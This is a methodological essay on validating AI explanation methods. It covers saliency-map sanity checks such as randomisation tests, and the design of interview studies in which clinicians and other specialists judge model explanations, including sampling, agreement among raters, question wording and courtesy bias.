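The next check is stability. Raising a patient's creatinine from 2.3 to 2.4 should not reorder the whole bar chart. Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotation of synthetic mammograms and found that the heat maps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed steady. Researchers should record the predictions as well as the maps, because a map should change if the model has started responding to something else. Stability alone proves little, since a method that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable.

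### The randomisation test

The best-known check of whether an explanation depends on the model comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A neural network processes an image in layers. The early ones typically respond to edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into something that can support a diagnosis. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The test destroys them step by step:

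1. Compute heat maps from the trained model for a set of images.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the maps for the same images again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new maps are to the originals. One measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

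A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so its maps should differ from the trained network's. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, with similar results. In a companion test, they trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

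Two methods passed, a plain gradient map and Grad-CAM. The maps from two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed no matter how much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any picture without using a trained model. A neurosurgeon could easily approve such a map because it would trace the tumour's outline.

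The problem was hard to spot by looking at the maps. With two further methods, the researchers could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of layers, even though the maps now differed from the originals in which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake maps from the network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones.

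*FedXCrop* (2026) offers a worked example for a model that detects crop diseases. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original maps over 40 images from the apple classes.

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last block of layers | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the four blocks below it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and four more | 0.15 | 0.23 |
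| and four more | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Grad-CAM's maps changed at once, while SmoothGrad's stayed close to the originals until the randomisation reached earlier layers. The paper concludes that the structure of the image determines much of a SmoothGrad map, whatever the classifier has learned. SmoothGrad had also pointed to lesions better than Grad-CAM, so a plant pathologist might well have preferred it. Jin and colleagues used SmoothGrad to produce the maps for the 35 neurosurgeons in their study.

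### What later work found

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) questioned how much the test can decide. Most of the original images contained a single object. Even a random network may respond to that object, and if it is also the correct answer, the random and trained networks will produce similar maps even when the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew the correct map. In one, each image was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, marking the relevant photograph with the trained network and both photographs with untrained ones. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

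Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with randomisation tests. First, pure noise does very well. A common similarity score includes the covariance of the two maps, which is about zero when both are noise, so a method that coloured pixels at random would seem highly sensitive to the model. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map will leave the grass unmarked both before and after randomisation, and the two maps should partly resemble each other. Binder and colleagues also compared methods by blurring parts of the image and measuring the change in the output. Guided Backpropagation, which does poorly on randomisation tests, clearly beat several gradient methods on the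 blurring test. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation tests should not be used to rank methods or be the only reason for dropping one.

These objections explain some failures but not all. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising the last block changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from one method, LeGrad, still correlated above 0.93 with the originals. The lower layers may have been the same, but the decision often changed, and a map that barely changes when the decision does cannot be explaining that decision. Anyone who runs the test should report how many predictions changed at each stage.

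The choice of measure also matters. For one kind of map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the top tenth of regions after full randomisation overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, because the maps were so smooth that any two of them had a high cosine. Judged by cosine alone, the result would look like a clear failure. One remedy is to include control comparisons. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, compares the trained model's explanations with those of randomised models. It also compares randomised models with each other and explanations with the raw input.

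The most relevant results for medicine come from *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which tested eight methods on chest X-rays. To pass, a map made after full randomisation had to differ from the original at least as much as maps of two different patients' X-rays usually differ. Five methods failed on images of collapsed lungs, and two failed on images of pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, contrary to the 2018 result. XRAI failed on both. It was the best of the eight at locating the disease and gave the most similar maps when the team trained the same network twice, so a radiologist judging by eye would probably have chosen it.

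Researchers therefore need to run the test on their own model rather than rely on a method's result on someone else's. If the predictions change but the maps do not, there is little point in showing specialists the maps as explanations of those predictions. If the maps also change, the method has met a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

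*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists the same test as suitable for written explanations and examples, given some way to measure how similar two of them are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A common technique splits a model's internal activity into thousands of components, and a second language model describes what each one responds to. An automatic score then measures how well the descriptions predict where the components are active. Heap and colleagues found that, in the larger models, the scores were often similar for trained models and for copies with random weights. The random models' components tended to respond to one word or a few, so their descriptions could be accurate without revealing anything that a model had learned. A specialist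 who checked such descriptions against the text would have good reason to approve them.

### Choosing specialists

The specialists should be independent of the developers. This rules out people who built the model, stand to gain from it, or labelled its training data. If a radiologist drew the outlines from which a model learned, the model will have learned some of her habits, and when she approves its heat maps she is partly agreeing with herself. In the melanoma study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues, the two dermatologists who judged the maps also co-wrote the paper. The 21 ophthalmologists who rated the retinal maps at least did not know that one of the methods was new.

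The specialists should also differ in seniority. The retinal study included seven retina specialists, seven other ophthalmologists and seven residents. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, although the retina specialists tended to score one method, Grad-CAM++, higher. With seven people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. Workplace matters too. Doctors at the hospital that supplied the data know its scanners and patients, and may recognise an artefact that outsiders would miss. Doctors elsewhere are better placed to notice that the model depends on a local practice. People who trained in different places are also less likely to make the same mistake.

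The specialists' knowledge has to fit the question. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) developed explanations for automatic controllers that run greenhouses, building climate systems and chemical plants. Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists all rated the explanations for both technical accuracy and clarity. Psychologists may judge clarity well, but an engineer would know better whether a reactor's pressure limit explains a valve's movement.

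Volunteers are a harder problem, because people who give up an hour to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer invites 60 cardiologists, half of them keen on AI and half sceptical. If 30% of the keen ones and 10% of the sceptics accept, the study has nine keen participants and three sceptics. If keen cardiologists approve 90% of explanations and sceptics 50%, the average across all 60 is 70%, but the average among participants will be about 80%. Inviting 600 cardiologists in the same way would make the result look more precise without reducing the error. Paying participants and recruiting through departments instead of open calls may help. Researchers can also ask about attitudes to AI before the interview, and report how many people they invited and how many refused.

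### How many specialists

Studies of this kind are small. The 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten clinicians, and 33 (65%) had ten or fewer. The reviewers treated having fewer than ten clinicians as a high risk of bias, partly because research on qualitative interviews suggests that about 12 participants are enough to reach saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. They describe their thresholds as somewhat arbitrary.

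Twelve interviews is a reasonable number for collecting themes. If a share *p* of all specialists would raise a certain objection, the chance that at least one of *n* participants raises it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 12 interviews, that chance is 93% for an objection that one specialist in five would raise, 72% for one in ten, and 46% for one in twenty. So a dozen interviews will reveal most common objections but miss many rare ones. A rare objection can still be the important one, for instance if only one specialist in twenty has worked with the scanner that causes an artefact.

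Estimating how many specialists approve takes many more interviews than finding out what opinions they hold, because an opinion only has to be heard once to be found. Even if the true approval rate were 78%, all 12 specialists in a study would approve about one time in twenty, so a unanimous result doesn't justify reporting "100% approval". For 12 approvals out of 12, the 95% lower bound on the rate is about 78% by the exact one-sided method, 76% by the Wilson interval (a common approximation), and 74% by the exact two-sided method. If ten of the 12 approve, the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 95%, which covers both a slim majority and near-unanimity. To show that at least 95% of specialists approve, a study would need 59 approvals in a row. These calculations also assume that the specialists are a random sample, which volunteers are not. The 15 cardiology interviews by Haas and colleagues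 are therefore a good number for learning what cardiologists object to, but too few to estimate what percentage of them object.

Showing each specialist more cases doesn't solve this. Twelve people who judge 20 explanations each produce 240 verdicts, but a lenient person will be lenient about all 20. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of verdicts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 240 verdicts are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. In the retinal study, the 20 extra scans added 240 ratings, but from only four doctors. Maliagkani and colleagues rightly treated these ratings as supporting evidence, since none of the differences between pairs of methods was statistically significant.

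### Measuring how far specialists agree

A study that uses specialists as the standard assumes that they agree with each other. If six of ten radiologists think the edge of a tumour is the best evidence of its grade and four think it is the tissue around it, no explanation that gives a single reason can match the views of more than 60% of them. An approval rate of 60% would then be the best possible result, but a reader who didn't know about the split would think it mediocre.

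The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Krippendorff recommended values of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. On the greenhouse cases that Naagarajan and colleagues used to compare raters, alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. The raters therefore disagreed about accuracy 88% as much as they would have by chance. The average accuracy score over all three applications was 3.29 out of 5, which probably reflects very different opinions rather than shared mild approval.

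Naagarajan and colleagues reply that low agreement is common with complex explanations, and that validation doesn't require consensus on absolute scores. They also asked their experts to choose between explanations, and the experts preferred the new method to two established ones in 62% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the question. This is a fair defence if the aim is to pick a method, because people who disagree about scores can still agree on which of two explanations is better. But it cannot support the claim that an explanation matches accepted knowledge. The better of two explanations may still be wrong, and when experts agree so little on accuracy, it isn't obvious what the accepted knowledge is.

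The best time to measure agreement among specialists is before any of them sees an explanation. Each specialist judges the same cases alone and writes down the reasons, and the researchers compare the answers. For heat-map explanations, they can compare the regions that different specialists outline. If two radiologists' outlines typically have an intersection over union of 0.6, a heat map that reaches 0.6 against either radiologist's outlines matches them as well as a colleague's would, and it makes no sense to demand 0.8. Cases on which specialists agree can then serve as the standard. Disputed cases are also worth including, since they may show whether specialists approve an explanation because it supports their own judgment, but researchers should report them separately.

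### Choosing cases

A few good-looking examples can make almost any method seem convincing. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a 2026 paper on brain scans, shows heat maps for three patients but adds that visual similarity between a map and a lesion "is not an evaluation". It therefore reports its measures for all 47 test patients. One measure is the share of the highlighting that falls inside the lesion, which the paper compares with the share of the image that the lesion occupies, the score an uninformative map would get. Specialists can't review every case, so a study needs several cases for each method, drawn by a rule that another team could repeat, such as "20 test scans selected by a random number generator with a published seed".

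A purely random draw of cases will contain few errors. If a model is 92% accurate, ten random cases have a 43% chance of including no wrong predictions. Some studies leave out the errors on purpose. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* applied its heat maps and randomisation test only to X-rays that the models had classified correctly, four for each model, and gave computing time as a reason. This is understandable for an illustration, but in an interview study it would remove the cases in which an explanation could do the most harm.

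It is better to divide the test cases into groups and draw at random from each. For 20 cases, a reasonable plan might be eight clear cases that the model got right, six that it got wrong, three with a predicted risk close to the threshold, and three from patient groups that were rare in the training data. Some images should contain more than one thing that a map could mark, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs illustrate.

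The study should then report results separately for each group. Suppose that specialists approve the explanations for 90% of correct predictions and 60% of wrong ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the overall approval rate is 75%. For a model that is right 92% of the time, the rate in practice would be about 88%. The separate figures are more informative than either average because they show that specialists approve the explanations for most wrong predictions.

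Researchers should not remove odd-looking explanations before the specialists see them. The retinal study did this openly, by excluding whole methods. One ophthalmologist and one AI specialist from the research team looked at 100 maps from each candidate method, and gave lower scores to maps that were diffuse or highlighted areas outside the retina. Only three methods went on to the 21 ophthalmologists, who rated how well the highlighted regions fitted the diagnosis. Both stages therefore selected for plausibility. If the model had responded to something in the background of the scans, a method that revealed this would have scored badly in the first stage, and the 21 ophthalmologists would never have seen its maps. The procedure makes sense as a way of finding plausible maps, and Maliagkani and colleagues say that their findings reflect plausibility and not the model's reasoning.

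For any stronger claim, the screening determines the result before the interviews begin. Suppose 70 of 100 explanations look sensible and 30 look odd, and specialists would approve 90% of the sensible ones and 10% of the odd ones. They would approve 66% overall. If the developer removes the odd ones first, the approval rate rises to 90%, although neither the method nor the model has improved.

Lago and colleagues recommend a milder form of the same screening. In their framework, a method must pass tests of consistency, plausibility and faithfulness, in that order, before it reaches medical experts. The aim is to save the experts' time, and the consistency and faithfulness tests are a sensible way to do that. But a method that accurately describes a faulty model will fail the plausibility test, so developers who follow this order should at least find out why a method failed. Researchers should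 exclude explanations from the interviews only for a technical defect, such as a blank image. They should write the exclusion rule beforehand and report how many explanations they excluded.

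## Conducting the interview

It is better to reveal the patient's record, the prediction and the explanation in stages, and to record an answer at each stage. Showing all three on one screen and asking whether the explanation makes sense is simplest, but nobody can tell afterwards what a yes meant. A cardiologist may say yes because she would have given the same reasons herself, because the reasons seem acceptable now that she has read them, or because she doesn't want to disappoint the person who built the software.

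### The order of the session

The steps below use the invented heart-failure patient with a predicted risk of 45%, whose bar chart shows +15 points for high creatinine and +14 for low sodium.

1. The cardiologist reads the record alone, estimates the risk and writes down the findings that decided it: "30%, mainly the low sodium." Neither the prediction nor the chart can have influenced this answer.
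2. The interviewer shows her the prediction without the chart, and she may revise her estimate. If she moves to 40% now, the researchers won't later credit the chart with the change.
3. She says what the model should have relied on to reach 45%, and what it should have ignored. This guards against hindsight, because many charts look like what one would have expected once one has seen them.
4. The interviewer shows the chart, explains how to read it and then keeps quiet for a minute. The cardiologist's first reaction is then to the chart and not to the interviewer's opinion of it.
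5. She restates the explanation in her own words, in case she has misread it. Misreadings did occur in the cardiology interviews by Haas and colleagues.
6. She names anything that is missing or wrong. Criticism becomes part of the task, so she doesn't have to volunteer it.
7. She estimates the risk again and says whether she would treat the patient differently. People can praise a chart that changes nothing, and here the interviewer finds out.

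Researchers can use the written answers to check what an approval means. Suppose a specialist wrote that sodium decided the case, but then says that a chart ranking creatinine first shows exactly what she was thinking. She may have learned something from the chart, or she may just be agreeable. The interviewer can ask her about the discrepancy.

The interviewer needs to ask separately about the specialist's own reasons and the reasons she expects from the model, because she and the model have different information. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), a junior intensive-care doctor pointed to the "many variables outside of obs" that go into a decision, meaning anything beyond routine observations such as pulse and blood pressure. If a patient's grey skin worries the doctor but nobody entered skin colour into the model, its absence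 from the explanation chart is a limit of the model, not a fault in the explanation.

### Evidence for asking before showing

People who read a suggested answer first may stay close to it, a tendency called anchoring. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers who study the inside of language models to judge automatic descriptions of features, which are components of a model's internal activity that respond to particular patterns in text. For each feature, the participants saw passages that activated it and phrases on which several automatic descriptions agreed. Two participants looked for a pattern in the passages before reading the phrases. The third read the phrases first and later reversed three judgments. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring and saw no such effect in the other two participants.

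In one of the three cases, the suggested phrase was "missing". The participant searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and judged the description inadequate. Closer inspection showed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and the participant then accepted the description. A suggestion can therefore lead to undeserved rejection as well as undeserved approval, in this case by narrowing what the participant looked for.

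This evidence is weak because there were only three participants, and nobody assigned them an order. The one who read the suggestions first also agreed slightly more with a reference set of labels, scoring 0.65 out of 1 on the features that participants labelled by hand, against 0.60 and 0.63 for the others. One of the researchers had compiled the reference set with a language model's help, so it isn't a perfect standard. A better reason to ask for the specialist's answer first is that the explanation can't influence an answer written before it appears.

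In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight German physicians each read ten case reports of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. They diagnosed each case as an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, rated their certainty, and wrote down their reasons before rating three short written explanations of the diagnosis. In eight of the ten cases, all the physicians gave the correct diagnosis, which provided a clear shared standard to compare the explanations against.

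However, the researchers weakened the comparison before it began. One type of explanation was meant to name the two inputs that had most influenced the prediction. If medical experts had not listed those inputs in advance as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential ones that were on the list. The physicians then rated this type the most plausible of the three. Asking questions in a careful order can't make up for explanations already edited to fit what specialists expect.

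Specialists who are asked for their answer first may then defend it, as the neurosurgeons in the study by Jin and colleagues may have done. Asking for percentages helps a little, since a doctor can move from 30% to 40% without admitting to a mistake. To measure how strong the effect is, researchers can skip the first step for a random half of the cases and compare the final estimates.

### Questions that allow a negative answer

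A specialist can answer "Does this match your experience?" without understanding the explanation, and saying yes is easier than saying no. The guide below lists such questions alongside ones that are harder to answer just to be polite.

| Stage | Leading question | Question that allows a negative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | "Would you also call this patient high-risk?" | "How likely is she to deteriorate, from 0 to 100%? Which findings decided it?" |
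| Prediction | "Our model is very accurate and gives 45%. Is that reasonable?" | "The model gives 45%. What is your estimate now?" |
| Expected reasons | "You'd expect creatinine to matter here, wouldn't you?" | "Of the values the model has, which should it have used, and which should it have ignored?" |
| Explanation | "Does this match your experience?" | "What would the model do if this value were normal?" |
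| Restating | "Is the chart clear?" | "How would you describe this chart to a colleague who can't see it?" |
| Faults | "Are you happy with the explanation?" | "What, if anything, is missing or wrong? Would it matter for this patient?" |
| Second decision | "Does the chart make you more confident?" | "What is your estimate now? What would you do next?" |

The question about a normal value has a right answer, which the researchers can find by changing the value and rerunning the model. If most specialists get it wrong, they haven't understood what the model does, even if they like the chart. The fault may lie with the form of explanation rather than the specialists. SHAP values are measured from the average prediction, not from a normal reading, and the effect of sodium may depend on the patient's other values. Many people would take a +14 for low sodium to mean that the risk would fall by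 14 points if the sodium were normal, when the actual fall could be 5 points or 25. A counterfactual explanation would have given the answer directly for whichever value it changed.

Questions about faults can also put pressure on specialists, because a conscientious one who is asked "What is wrong with this?" will find something. Asking "What, if anything, is wrong with this?" helps. So does the follow-up question about whether the fault matters for the patient, which separates real objections from remarks about the colours. The interviewer should also ask the same questions about every explanation, including those that look obviously good.

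### What each format can record

Interviewers can combine several ways of collecting answers, each with its own blind spots.

| Format | Can record | Cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured questions, with set topics and free follow-up | Objections and needs that the researchers had not foreseen | How specialists would behave on a busy ward |
| Thinking aloud while working on the case | Where specialists look, in what order, and where they get confused | Judgments too quick or wordless to report, or their normal working speed |
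| Scenario exercises built around a chosen situation | Reactions to a conflict, an error or a borderline case | Reactions to situations that the researchers left out |
| Rating scales | Numerical differences between explanations or groups | The reasons for a score, or whether the person understood |

In *Clinicians’ Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) held semi-structured interviews with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, each lasting about half an hour. The interviewer used a toy example to explain SHAP values, counterfactual explanations and a rule-based model, then asked what the clinicians thought of each. The questions were mostly worded neutrally, and one asked for both positive and negative feelings about AI.

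The clinicians preferred SHAP values, which they could take in at a glance, but some distrusted them for the same reason. One found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable". A rating scale would probably have missed this doubt and recorded only the preference. Two of the ten who discussed the methods said they already knew SHAP-style charts and might favour them for that reason. The rule method was the researchers' own, so if the clinicians knew this, they did not prefer SHAP out of courtesy. But none of them had to use an explanation in caring for a patient, and the interviews can't show which method clinicians would read correctly. Röber and colleagues themselves warn that a simple explanation may encourage confirmation bias when it fits what the user expects.

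A common rating scale is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which people rate how much they agree that an explanation is, for example, satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete. It is quick and lets researchers compare studies. But a person who has misread an explanation can still be fully satisfied with it, and because the statements are favourable, people who tend to agree with what they read will raise the score.

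Ratings can also conflict with each other. The physicians in the study by Liedeker and colleagues gave the explanations moderate to good scores for comprehensibility and rated the best type as plausible. Yet most gave low scores when asked whether they would explain a case to a colleague in a similar way. The researchers could make sense of this only by interviewing them. The physicians said they knew nothing about the reliability of the explanations or the uncertainty of the predictions, and that simple and difficult cases came with the same types of explanation. In their own written reasons, they often justified a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives, but they gave low ratings to the explanations that did this.

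### Fourteen clinicians and conflicting explanations

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, a problem that ordinary interviews tend to miss. Rahman and colleagues built a scenario exercise around this problem. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. In two scenarios with real patient data, the clinicians saw a correct prediction and the three main factors behind it according to each of two methods. In the first scenario, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the other method did not list it. In the second, both methods listed the sign but ranked it differently.

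The conflict did not trouble the clinicians much. One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", since the staff would examine the patient anyway. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions matter more for trust than accurate explanations. Twelve linked trust to how well the tool matched their own thinking, and a neonatal doctor preferred one method's explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

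This attitude is reasonable at the bedside, where an alarm prompts the doctor to check on the patient and form her own view of the cause. It is less reassuring as evidence about the explanations. If two methods give different main reasons for the same prediction, at least one is incomplete or misleading, unless they define importance differently. The clinicians could not tell which, so they relied on plausibility.

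The design also made discrepancies between explanations easy to tolerate, because every prediction was correct. Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians may accept discrepancies as long as the prediction is accurate, but when the alarm sounds, nobody knows whether it is. A third scenario with a false alarm would have been useful. If conflicting explanations had made the clinicians more suspicious of the false alarm than of the true ones, developers would have a reason to show the conflict instead of hiding it.

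### Predictions without explanations

Sometimes specialists can't say what they want from an explanation until they have a prediction in front of them. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it introduced a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers first asked clinicians what explanations they would need. Even with mock-ups, the clinicians struggled to answer in the abstract and were focused on real patients.

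The team then showed the clinicians only the predictions and waited for questions. To protect the infants, the hospital allowed the team to reveal a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians always made their own judgment first.

For the first infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and shrugged. It also gave 1% for the second, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, called Hanne in the paper, asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" Disagreeing with the model prompted this request, which direct questions had not. Over the next few days, a researcher also watched three clinicians settle a difference of opinion about another infant. They replayed a ten-second clip, pointing and nodding until they agreed, and barely described what they saw.

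The developers drew a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window of the video. The model gave the third infant an overall risk of 8%, with a rise near the end of the video. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own. The model gave the eighth infant a risk of 76%, though the clinicians had seen little risk. Hanne's reaction was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the disorder but decided to monitor the infant more closely.

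Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the clinicians wanted to test predictions against their own judgment and did not need an explanation of how the model worked. The study is good evidence for what clinicians find helpful and for the value of showing them cases on which they and the model disagree, but much weaker evidence on whether their trust was justified. Nine in ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so a program that always answered "low risk" would also have agreed with the clinicians most of the time. Clinicians usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy confidently until the child is one or two years old, and those in the study had started to rely on the graph long before then.

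The clenched fist illustrates why specialists should restate an explanation in their own words. The graph showed only when the predicted risk rose, and the clinicians suggested the fist as the reason. If an interviewer asks what the explanation shows and a specialist answers "the model noticed the fist", the specialist has added a reason that the graph does not contain. The researchers could test that reason by checking whether the predicted risk also rises in other clips with a clenched fist.

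Observation of this kind is time-consuming. Covering nine infants and three clinicians took 73 hours in the clinic, and the hospital had to approve the observation. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study in which interviews were the most efficient way to find out what explanations people need, though that study compared interviews only with focus groups and surveys. A quicker compromise is to begin an ordinary interview with two or three predictions without explanations, at least one of which the specialist is likely to dispute, and write down the questions they prompt.

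### Courtesy towards the developer

People who take part in a study often work out what the researcher hopes to find and give answers that support it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this with 450 men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same video on two identical phones, said that one of them used her new video player, and asked which looked better, if either. Of 200 participants, 56 saw no difference, and the rest preferred her phone by about 2.5 to 1 (103 to 41).

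| Participants and interviewer | Preferred hers | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Rickshaw drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| University students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| University students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |

In the second experiment, one of the videos was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse one. When the local interviewer said it was hers, 18 did. When the foreign interviewer said the same, 27 did, more than chose the better video. Among students, the number who preferred the worse video rose from 1 to 10 out of 50.

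None of these people were specialists judging explanations. The drivers showed the five-to-one preference when their interviewer had much higher status and needed a translator, and Dell and colleagues could not tell how much each factor contributed. Neither is likely to apply when a graduate student interviews a senior cardiologist. The students are a closer comparison because they attended an elite scientific institute and had about the same standing as the interviewers. They still preferred the interviewer's phone by 49 to 25. Some gave technical reasons, and one praised the "better frame rate" of a video identical to the other. Dell and colleagues think such participants believed what they said. If so, a radiologist could justify a favorable judgment in detail, and sincerely, and still be influenced by courtesy toward the interviewer.

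In medical studies, participants' familiarity with the researchers may matter more than status. Rahman and colleagues began recruiting among their current and former collaborators, at least two researchers attended each interview, and the scenarios used a prototype of a tool they planned to pilot. They also asked the participants to comment on their preliminary findings, and eight of the 14 replied. This was a sensible way to check whether the researchers had understood the participants, but it could not show whether politeness had influenced the participants' answers.

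An interviewer who introduces "our new explanation method" can influence the ratings with the word "new". Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) found in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* that labelling a device "new" changed people's preferences more than their performance with it.

The main remedy is an interviewer who did not build the method and has no stake in it. However, an outsider may miss an important remark or be unable to answer a technical question. A developer can prepare written answers to likely questions and listen to the recordings later, but should stay out of the room. The script should leave out who made the explanation and how well it has performed. Specialists need to know who runs and funds the study before they consent to it, so researchers can conceal which explanation is theirs but not their interest in the result. Dell and colleagues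 also advise asking for facts instead of opinions, as the question about a normal value does. This narrows the interview, since some of what developers want to learn is a matter of opinion, such as whether a chart would annoy people at three in the morning.

### What specialists know about their own reasons

Even honest specialists may be wrong about how they reached a judgment. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people asked for the causes of their own behaviour mostly give causes that sound plausible. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had influenced them.

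Another experiment is closer to a clinical judgment. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Their accounts correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for her intelligence (1 would be a perfect match), −0.31 for how much they liked her, and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. People who had never read the file and only guessed how such details would affect someone gave nearly the same answers as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report counts as real insight only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

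By that test, a cardiologist who says low sodium decided the case may be repeating textbook knowledge about sodium. She could be right, as the participants were about intelligence, but another cardiologist could have given the same reason without knowing how she thinks.

Critics of this argument objected that Nisbett and Wilson never properly defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data with different statistics found signs that participants did have some access to their reasons. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes a polarised debate between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. Ericsson and Simon defended thinking aloud, arguing that people can report what is in their mind while they work even if they can't reconstruct it later. Nisbett and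 Wilson allowed that some of their participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that people might do better if told in advance to watch their own thinking.

Both sides would advise an interviewer to ask early. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become less accurate and more stereotyped with delay. Liedeker and colleagues interviewed physicians about their low ratings only after analysing the survey, and opened each interview by presenting the results. The delay and the presentation are reasons for some caution about the physicians' explanations, which may have been the ones any informed reader of the results would give.

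Thinking aloud reduces the delay, but it can slow people down or change how they work, and it suits some skills better than others. One of the Norwegian clinicians described recognising cerebral palsy as a "gut feeling" from watching the child, which leaves little to say aloud.

A stricter remedy is to test the specialist the same way as the model, by changing one input. Researchers can show the cardiologist two versions of a patient, one with a sodium of 128 and one with a normal 140, with several other cases in between. If she names sodium as the deciding factor but estimates 30% both times, sodium probably did not decide her estimate. This method requires extra cases, and the researchers have to change enough incidental details that she doesn't recognise the patient.

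Most studies don't need this stricter test, because they use the written reasons as a standard for plausibility. For that purpose, the reasons only have to show what a competent cardiologist thinks *should* matter, and people are much better at reporting that. Researchers need the stricter test if they want to claim that the model and the specialists reason alike.

### Fitting the session into an hour

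Liedeker and colleagues' survey took about an hour and a half for ten cases with three explanations each, and Kim and colleagues kept their participants for three hours. Few hospital doctors will agree to give that much time. If the full sequence takes six minutes per case, and the introduction and closing questions take another 12, an hour is enough for eight cases.

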